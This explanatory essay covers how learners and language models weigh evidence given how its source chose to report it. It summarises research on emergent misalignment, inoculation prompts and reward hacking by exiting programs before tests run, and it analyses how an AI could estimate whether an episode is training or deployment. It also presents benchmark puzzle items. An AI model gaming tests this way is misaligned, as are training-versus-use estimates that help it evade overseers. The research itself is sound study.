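Labeling each training example with its source lets a learner take into account how that source reports. Suppose half of a training set comes from a source that is right 95% of the time about yes-or-no questions, and half from one that is right 60% of the time. A learner who starts undecided and sees no labels should believe each statement with probability 0.775. If the sources are labeled, the learner can believe statements from the first with probability 0.95 and those from the second with 0.60.

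A learner could work out these rates by comparing each source's past statements with facts it knows from elsewhere. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that training alone may teach language models to do something like this. Most of their experiments used language models, and one used images of handwritten digits.

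Other researchers add an explanation of why a training example looks the way it does. A model trained on code with hidden security flaws may also behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One interpretation is that the code is evidence about what kind of assistant would write it. If a malicious assistant would write such code unasked with probability 0.9 and an ordinary one with probability 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 90. But if the user had asked for insecure code and an ordinary assistant would comply with probability 0.8, the ratio is only about 1.1.

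*Inoculation prompting* uses this difference. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it afterwards. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* appeared in October 2025. In the first, researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models very rarely showed this trait without an instruction, and showed no emergent misalignment when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

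The trait had not disappeared, though. The instruction "You are evil" brought it back easily, and "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree. Even instructions to write secure code had some effect. Training had therefore tied the behaviour to a context broader than the exact words of the training instruction. This fits the idea that the model learned when such code appears, but it gives little assurance about untested contexts.

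The second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used a harmless example to test a theory of when the method works. The researchers split 3,372 instructions evenly between training and evaluation. The training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief, but the aim was to teach only playfulness. When instructed to be brief during training, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training and learned almost none of the brevity.

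How the instruction changed the model's answers before training predicted the strength of the effect. If an instruction already produces brief answers, training adds little. In one case, the instruction brought out more of the trait than the training signal favoured, and the model ended up with less of the trait than it started with. The theory assumes that the change in behaviour with the instruction is in fixed proportion to the change without it, which the researchers call its strongest assumption.

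*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to supply the explanation in advance. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented *reward hacking* (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, possibly because they offered only a general view that the model had to apply itself, whereas inoculation prompting attaches the explanation to each example. But this experiment used reinforcement learning, while the insecure-code experiment used training on fixed examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

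### How often the observation occurs

The method of listing worlds and reports assumes that the agent receives one report in each world. If the agent can receive the same report several times and can't tell the occasions apart, there are two ways to count. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

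In 100 runs of the experiment, the coin lands heads about 50 times. If Beauty counts runs, the answer is 1/2. But she wakes once in each run with heads and twice in each run with tails, so about 50 of the 150 awakenings occur in runs with heads, and if she counts awakenings, the answer is 1/3. Philosophers call the defenders of these answers *halfers* and *thirders*.

The full update gives heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3, depending on what Beauty counts as a world. If a world is a whole run of the experiment, "I wake at least once" has probability 1 under both heads and tails, so heads stays at 1/2. If a world is a day within a run, there are four worlds, each with probability 1/4, and she is awake in all except Tuesday after heads. Eliminating that world leaves heads with probability 1/3.

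*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2004) analyses the two counts with a model computer scientists use for systems without a shared clock. In this model, the difficulty comes from Beauty not knowing what time it is. It would remain without the drug if she couldn't notice time passing.

Elga argues that the probability of heads is 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, and if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The three possible awakenings must then have equal probability. Halpern replies that Beauty doesn't learn that it is Monday. If she counts runs and divides the probability of tails equally between the two days, heads has probability 1/2 and "tails, and it is Monday" has probability 1/4, so on the supposition that it is Monday, heads has probability 2/3. But in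 a version where the researchers sometimes tell her on Monday what day it is, equally often after heads and tails, she gives heads 1/2 when they tell her. As in Monty Hall, supposing a fact and learning it can lead to different answers. This removes Elga's argument for 1/3 but doesn't prove that the answer is 1/2.

An agent's possible reports must not all move a belief in the same direction, and this check seems to favour the halfers. A thirder gives heads 1/2 on Sunday but knows that the figure will be 1/3 on waking. Halpern gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99, where the agent wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. A thirder is then 99% sure of heads on Sunday but knows they will be 99% sure of tails on waking. Halpern proves that counting runs never violates the check as long as the agent doesn't forget, whereas counting awakenings can. A thirder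 can answer that the check assumes each report arrives once per run, which isn't true here.

Bets don't settle the matter either. If Beauty earns $1 for each correct answer, always saying "tails" earns $1 on average and always saying "heads" earns $0.50, which fits the thirders' view. If she can earn the $1 only once per run, both answers earn the same on average. For each side, Halpern gives a set of bets that looks fair to someone on that side but loses them $5 whichever way the coin lands. One of the sets comes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock.

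| Bets | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Against 1/2: on Sunday, $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails; at each awakening, $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads | −15 + 10 = −5 | 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 |
| Against 1/3: on Sunday, $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads; on waking, $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, settled once per run | 15 − 20 = −5 | −15 + 10 = −5 |

*Bayesian Beauty* reports that there is no general agreement on a solution and says that thirders are safe from sure losses of this kind. The second claim is consistent with Halpern's table if we exclude bets that Beauty can accept twice but that settle only once.

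Another approach is to ask which plan Beauty should adopt on Sunday. Schwarz, a halfer, points out that any plan fixes her beliefs on both mornings, because her beliefs on Tuesday will be reset to what they were on Monday. But the best plan still depends on how we score it. Under Brier loss, the best answer is 1/3 if we add up the errors at every awakening and 1/2 if we average them within each run.

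### Judy Benjamin and Sleeping Beauty

*Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens, 2010) compares the Sleeping Beauty puzzle with the Judy Benjamin problem. In the extreme version of that problem, the message from headquarters rules out one of four equally likely areas, just as waking up rules out Tuesday after heads. Bovens concludes that both puzzles should have the same answer, a probability of 1/3 for Red territory and for heads.

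Luc Bovens and José Luis Ferreira replied in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* that this argument leaves out the protocol, which can differ between two puzzles with the same table of possibilities.

If headquarters always names one of the two Red areas, its possible messages overlap and the naive update fails. Beauty's possible reports are "awake" and "asleep", which can't both be true on the same day. If each day is treated as a separate world, the CAR condition therefore holds and the naive answer of 1/3 is correct. This distinguishes the two puzzles, but it doesn't refute the halfers, who deny that Beauty should treat days as worlds.

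Woodcock (2025), in *Let's Make a Deal*, holds that Sleeping Beauty and Monty Hall are the same "paradox". Janssen and Pernice, in *Sleeping Beauty on Monty Hall*, replace the awakenings with contestants on a game show. Suppose two people are waiting, and a show flips a fair coin, then invites one of them at random after heads and both after tails. Each person has a 1/2 probability of being invited under heads and 1 under tails, so someone who is invited should give heads a probability of 1/3. This calculation is uncontroversial for separate people, but there is disagreement over whether two awakenings of one person are like invitations to two people.

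### Training or use

An AI system can face the same question about its own situation. Each episode may start from the same trained system with no memory of the others, so the system may find many of them hard to tell apart. Suppose it is trying to determine whether the current episode is part of its training or its use after release.

If the numbers of episodes are known, the two counts agree. With 1,000 matching episodes in training and 9,000 in use, both give a probability of 0.9 that the current episode is in use. They differ when the system is also uncertain about something that changes the total. Suppose the developer is equally likely to release the system or shelve it after training. Either way, 1,000 episodes in training look like this one, and release would add 9,000 in use.

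| | Counting runs | Counting episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the system | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| This episode belongs to use | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Here a run means the system's whole history, including its training and any later use. Someone who counts runs keeps the probability of release at 1/2 and assigns nine tenths of that, or 9/20, to use. Someone who counts episodes gives release ten times the weight of shelving, because release produces ten times as many matching episodes.

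Details within the episode can matter more than the choice between the counts. Suppose the input contains an artificial-looking file name that appears in 5% of the training episodes and 0.1% of those in use. About 50 training episodes match with or without release, and release adds only about 9 more. The probability of use is then 1/2 × 9/59 = 0.08 by the first count and 9/(50 + 59) = 0.08 by the second. Halpern's analysis shows more generally that the two counts coincide exactly when every possible run contains the same number of matching occasions. If a detail is much rarer in use than in training, release hardly changes that number.

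Which count is appropriate depends partly on the purpose of the estimate. The second count is better calibrated if the system's answer is recorded in every episode and compared with the truth, since each episode contributes one answer. If the question is how often the developer releases such systems, with each system given equal weight, the first count is better calibrated. Neither result settles which count the word "probability" ought to refer to.

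Both calculations also need the number of episodes in use. A system that has learned only from training episodes has no record of episodes in use, so positivity fails again, and reweighting its training data cannot supply the number. The system has to rely on other evidence, such as documents that describe how developers release and use similar systems. Developers could add transcripts from use to a later system's training data, but that system would then need information about how they selected the transcripts.

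## Testing whether AI systems allow for how their inputs were chosen

Someone or something, such as a search engine, a salesman or the user, selects most of what a language model reads while it works. To test whether the model allows for this, an experimenter has to keep the report the same and change only the procedure that produced it. If both change, the experimenter can't tell which change the model responded to.

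### Building a test item

The ten coin tosses used earlier to explain selective reporting make a good test question. Every version describes a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 3/4 of the time, and a person who tossed it ten times and truthfully reports heads on tosses 2, 5 and 9. One more sentence explains how the person chose what to report. The model then gives the probability that the coin is biased.

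| How the person chose | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Picked the three toss numbers before the first toss | 0.77 |
| Drew three toss numbers from a hat without looking at the results | 0.77 |
| Named three of the heads at random | 0.51 |
| Named the first three heads | 0.05 |
| Named three tails at random if there were that many, and otherwise three heads at random | 0.91 |

The person who prefers to name tails reports heads only if there were at most two tails. This has probability 0.055 with the fair coin and 0.526 with the biased one, so the likelihood ratio is 9.6.

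The procedure is ignorable in the first two versions, so they serve as controls. A model that answers 0.77 to all five ignores the procedure. One that lowers its answer whenever the text mentions a choice will get the hat version wrong. The version with a preference for tails exposes a model that has only learned to discount the evidence, because its correct answer is higher than the naive one.

The item can also measure partial corrections. A model that answers 0.77 to the controls and 0.64 to the three random heads has made half the correction, which puts it near the middle of the scale Enke used for people.

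The experimenter can test whether the model has the necessary skill by separately asking how probable it is that a fair coin lands heads at least three times in ten tosses. A model that correctly answers 0.945 but still gives 0.77 for the three random heads can do that part of the arithmetic but didn't apply it. The experimenter can also put the same facts into a long document, where the sentence about the procedure is one detail among many.

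Models may also answer from memory, because they have read many discussions of famous puzzles. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Models that did well on the originals often failed the easy versions, sometimes by repeating the steps of the harder solution. Every model did better when the researchers also changed the story, so memory of the original caused at least some of the failures. The coin item should therefore appear in several stories and with new numbers.

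### Probability puzzles

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested language models from eight families (ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1, GLM 5, Grok 4, Kimi 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5), with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models were given 50 standard probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones, four times each. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard problems and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive set, at 0.84.

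The researchers also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that had the same structure, and accuracy was more than 20% lower on the disguised versions on average. These versions are among the 20 in the set, so the 0.59 already includes this loss. Some of the stronger models still recognised the originals behind the disguises, so the comparison may understate how much the models rely on memory.

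One item resembles the Monty Hall problem, but the contestant should stay instead of switching. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. The contestant wants the "golden" sheep, which a billionaire will pay a great deal to get back. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door that the contestant didn't choose and that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two. He reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a 1/2 chance of doing so. The golden sheep is therefore behind the contestant's door with probability 2/3.

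Several models said to switch, as in the familiar puzzle. The item is well designed in that each answer points to a different way of reasoning. "Switch" is the remembered answer, "equivalent" is the naive update and "stay" is the full update. But the item lacks a control in which the host opens one of the other doors blindly and happens to show the ordinary sheep, which would make "equivalent" correct. Asking about both hosts would show whether a model that says "stay" is responding to how the host chose the door.

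Only a few of the 20 problems depend on how someone came to know a fact, so the 0.59 mostly measures other things. The answers to those few also rest on different assumptions. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), the full collection, includes a problem in which a man steals two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. The published probability of two petunias is 1/2, which assumes that Bob glimpsed one plant at random. Conditioning only on the fact that at least one is a petunia gives 1/3.

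In another problem, two coins fall to the ground from a till of 12 coins, 3 of which are new. A man says that at least one new coin is showing heads. The published probability of two heads is 10/21, which conditions only on his statement being true. Glimpsing one of the two coins at random and seeing a new coin showing heads would give 1/2. A model that treated both observations the same way would get one of the problems wrong. The wording partly justifies the difference, since the man seems to see both coins, but he still chose what to say about them.

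Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when the user gave only the answer, by 7% when the user added an argument the researchers had written, and by 34% when the user added an argument from another model. For each problem, the researchers took that model's argument from the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong. The prompt therefore contained evidence selected to be plausible, with no mention of the selection.

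### Advice from people with motives

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on whether models discount motivated claims.

In the first, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow circles were in an image. The second player had a harder image with the same answer, and could revise their guess after seeing either a number the first player offered as advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Both moved further toward spied answers than toward advice, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. People do the same, but they moved only slightly further toward spied answers (37% of the way) than toward advice (34%). Step-by-step reasoning made the models move further toward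 both advice and spied answers.

This comes close to changing only the procedure. But the number given as advice could differ from the spied answer, and the researchers didn't compute how far the second player should move. The models made a distinction in a sensible direction, but the experiment can't show whether the distinction was the right size.

The second experiment used Oktar and colleagues' model of goodwill and incentives. Ten language models rated recommendations about finance, housing and medicine from four kinds of adviser at four levels of incentive. They also rated each adviser's trustworthiness and the appeal of each incentive. Their ratings of the recommendations correlated with the rational predictions at 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning models did worse, at 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33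 for DeepSeek-R1. Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

These figures measure how consistent each language model was with its own ratings of trust and incentives, because the researchers fitted the rational model to those ratings. A model that trusted every salesman far too much could therefore still score close to 1. Some models' scores also varied with their role. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the one receiving the recommendation and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

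The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with brand and product names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B judged the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model never exceeded 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, 8 of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. Agreement was generally better for short transcripts than long ones.

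A low correlation here could have causes other than gullibility. Little varied in the controlled stories except the adviser and the incentive, but the adverts describe 300 different products, and a careful reader would let those descriptions affect the estimate of quality. All the channels also had sponsors, so there was probably less variation in incentives for the models to respond to.

*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) adapts the comparison of advice and spied answers to translation lessons, in which a teacher either corrects a student or accidentally reveals their own translation.

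### Reports of unknown reliability

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested newer models in a game with an exact Bayesian answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees a chip from the chosen urn, and another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the participant's reliability q. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, then

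P(red report | red urn) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p and q are both 0.8, this is 0.68. By symmetry, the probability of a red report from the blue urn is 0.32, so the likelihood ratio is 2.1, compared with 4 for a chip the model observes directly. If q is 1/2, the ratio is 1 and the report gives no information about the urn.

The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the participant. GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort set q to exactly 1/2 for 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other values averaged 0.85 for Black participants and 0.81 for white participants, so an audit of those cases alone would have missed the problem. At most 1.4% of any model's answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that the models were declining to judge rather than expressing strong distrust. Claude Opus 5 never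 set q to 1/2 in 1,320 sessions.

The models' responses often included the explanation that they had no track record for the participant. But a reliability of 1/2 is a definite and rather odd belief about the reporting procedure, because it means that the participant reports the wrong colour as often as the right one.

Warnings made the results worse. At low reasoning effort, Luna declined to judge 34% of the Black-described participants and 13% of the white-described ones. After a warning that the participant's reports were not always accurate, the figures rose to 72% and 37%. An instruction to treat the description as irrelevant made Luna decline to judge most participants, including those with no description.

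Feedback worked better. The researchers repeated the game for twelve rounds, scored the model's estimates of reliability, and told it after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Scoring without revealing the truth didn't have this effect. With scoring alone, Luna at low effort kept q at 1/2 for all twelve rounds.

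How information is presented to a model can also affect how much weight the model gives it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares coin-toss evidence presented as a full record, a summary or only a stated rate. On one question, Qwen3.5-122B gave a record of 16 tosses about as much weight as 3.5 tosses deserve, but gave a stated rate the weight of about 73 tosses.

### Documents that someone else selected

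*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) examined what happens when another system chooses what an agent reads. The posts came from a pool of 100 artificial ones about remote work, balanced for how strong their views were and how heated their language was. After reading 50 posts, a model chose a return to the office (scored 0), hybrid work (1) or remote-first work (2).

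Llama 3.2-3B chose remote-first work in all 50 trials after a balanced selection of posts, and in all 50 after a selection that favoured remote work. After a selection that favoured the office, it chose hybrid work in 34 of 50 trials, a shift of 0.68. Reordering the same posts shifted its decisions by only 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. Gemma 4-e4b chose hybrid work in every trial.

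Usman then gave seven open-weight models files of 45 documents, with and without a warning that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one side on purpose. The warning reduced the average effect of one-sided selection by only 0.025, which could easily be chance.

Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), running inside OpenAI's Codex agent, were more resistant. With 45 documents, no shift was individually significant across 18 combinations of version and decision, and the largest was 0.40. With only five documents, some shifts reached 0.75. This may be because a long file with nearly all its arguments on one side looks selected, while five documents could agree by chance, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

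As Usman emphasises, the audit measures influence, not error. A reader who knows nothing about the selection may be right to change its mind after reading 40 posts in favour of offices, but one who knows that someone picked them from a pool with equally many on the other side has learned almost nothing about which side is stronger. The comparison with and without the warning is closest to the coin item, since the documents stay the same and only the information about the procedure changes. But the posts are opinions with no known likelihoods, and the warning is only that the ranking may be biased, so nobody can calculate how much the effect should shrink.

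*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the twelve models tested preferred some sources over others even when the content was equivalent, and that instructions to disregard the source had little effect. Models also responded differently to a news source's age and to its founding year, although both give the same information. Preferring reputable sources can be reasonable, but an inconsistency like this shows an error even when we don't know how much weight a source deserves.

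### Fabricated statistics

A source's numbers can be evidence of how it produced them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics. For example, it reported a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on 2,400 customers, when a sample of that size would give an interval almost 60 times as wide.

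When models reviewed this kind of claim by itself, they caught the flaw 95% to 100% of the time. Results were uneven on harder examples. Most models missed a flawed p-value in a marketing claim, and the best, GPT 5.4, caught it only 23% of the time. Under the same instructions, the models also criticised every valid claim, so criticising a flawed one did not by itself show that they could tell good statistics from bad.

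In the group discussion, models seldom acted on such flaws. A source that gave valid statistics was more influential than one that only described its methods, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of this increase. The five models with readable reasoning questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval, it endorsed the source about half the time.

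Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions, from a general request to think critically to a checklist naming the exact flaws. They conclude that the instructions produced only general scepticism, because models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones. Their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, the checklist lowered GPT 5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. It also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics more than its reliance on valid ones, but it increased two open models' reliance on both. Even the good results don't offer a practical defence, because the checklist's writer has to know the flaw in advance.

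### Agents that search for themselves

An agent that runs its own searches helps determine what it sees. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events. The first page of search results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The agent could make three calls in total, each to search or to open a document.

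Putting the wrong document first made agents more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The increase was 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was detectable in nine of the ten models. Missing responses left the result for Claude Fable 5 unclear. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence into the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one model. This fits Usman's result, since the models in that study also received every post, regardless of order. Xiao and Yu's two conditions also differed in other ways, including the cost of opening documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

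Some models went wrong because they stopped reading too soon. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but adopted it in 43% of the 142 trials where it left that document unopened. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document, so reading more would not have been enough to correct it.

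A user's guess can have a similar effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points, and it became 55.5 points less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion. Its searches often repeated the suggested name, so they returned documents containing it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss. An instruction to look for contrary evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more contrary documents.

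### Ability and use

Models tend to do better when a question directs them to a source's reliability or motives than when they have to think of these during another task. Pradhan and Goley provide the clearest evidence, because they tested the same kind of claim in both settings. Claude Opus 4.5 always found the impossible interval when it reviewed the claim alone, but questioned it only 15% of the time in the discussion. The instructions may explain part of this gap, since they asked only the reviewer to find statistical flaws. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop from short stories to real adverts, although the adverts also differed in content. Enke's participants, too, could often do a calculation that they failed to apply.

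Reminding people of the hidden numbers helped many of them, but reminders affected models inconsistently. They helped somewhat with the adverts, did little for the selected documents, and made models discard useful reports in the urn game. This may be because a general warning gives a model reason to distrust the naive update but no probabilities to replace it with. A model can calculate an answer from "the person named three of the heads at random" but not from "reports are not always accurate". Showing models which reports were true gave them the missing information and worked better than the warnings. None of these studies compared a general warning with an exact description of the procedure.

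| Study | What changed between versions | Is there a correct answer to compare with? |
|---|---|---|
| Avena and colleagues | Wording of puzzles | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Advice or spied answer, adviser, incentive | No, only a check of consistency |
| Arnold and colleagues | Description of the reporter | Yes, but models don't know the true reliability |
| Usman | Selection of documents, order, warning | No |
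| Pradhan and Goley | Whether the statistics were possible | In part: impossible statistics should add no influence |
| Xiao and Yu | Order of results, user's guess | Yes |

None of the studies in the table both changes only the stated reporting procedure and computes the correct answer for each version. So they don't show whether models that discount selected evidence discount it by the right amount, or whether those models would also raise a probability when the procedure calls for it. They also don't test whether models treat a source's silence as evidence, or how models handle a source that adapts to the way they update.

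The coin item could answer the first two questions, but it tells the model how the person chose. In ordinary use, a model often has to notice that this information is missing. An experimenter could test whether it does by leaving out the sentence about the procedure and seeing whether the model asks how the person chose.
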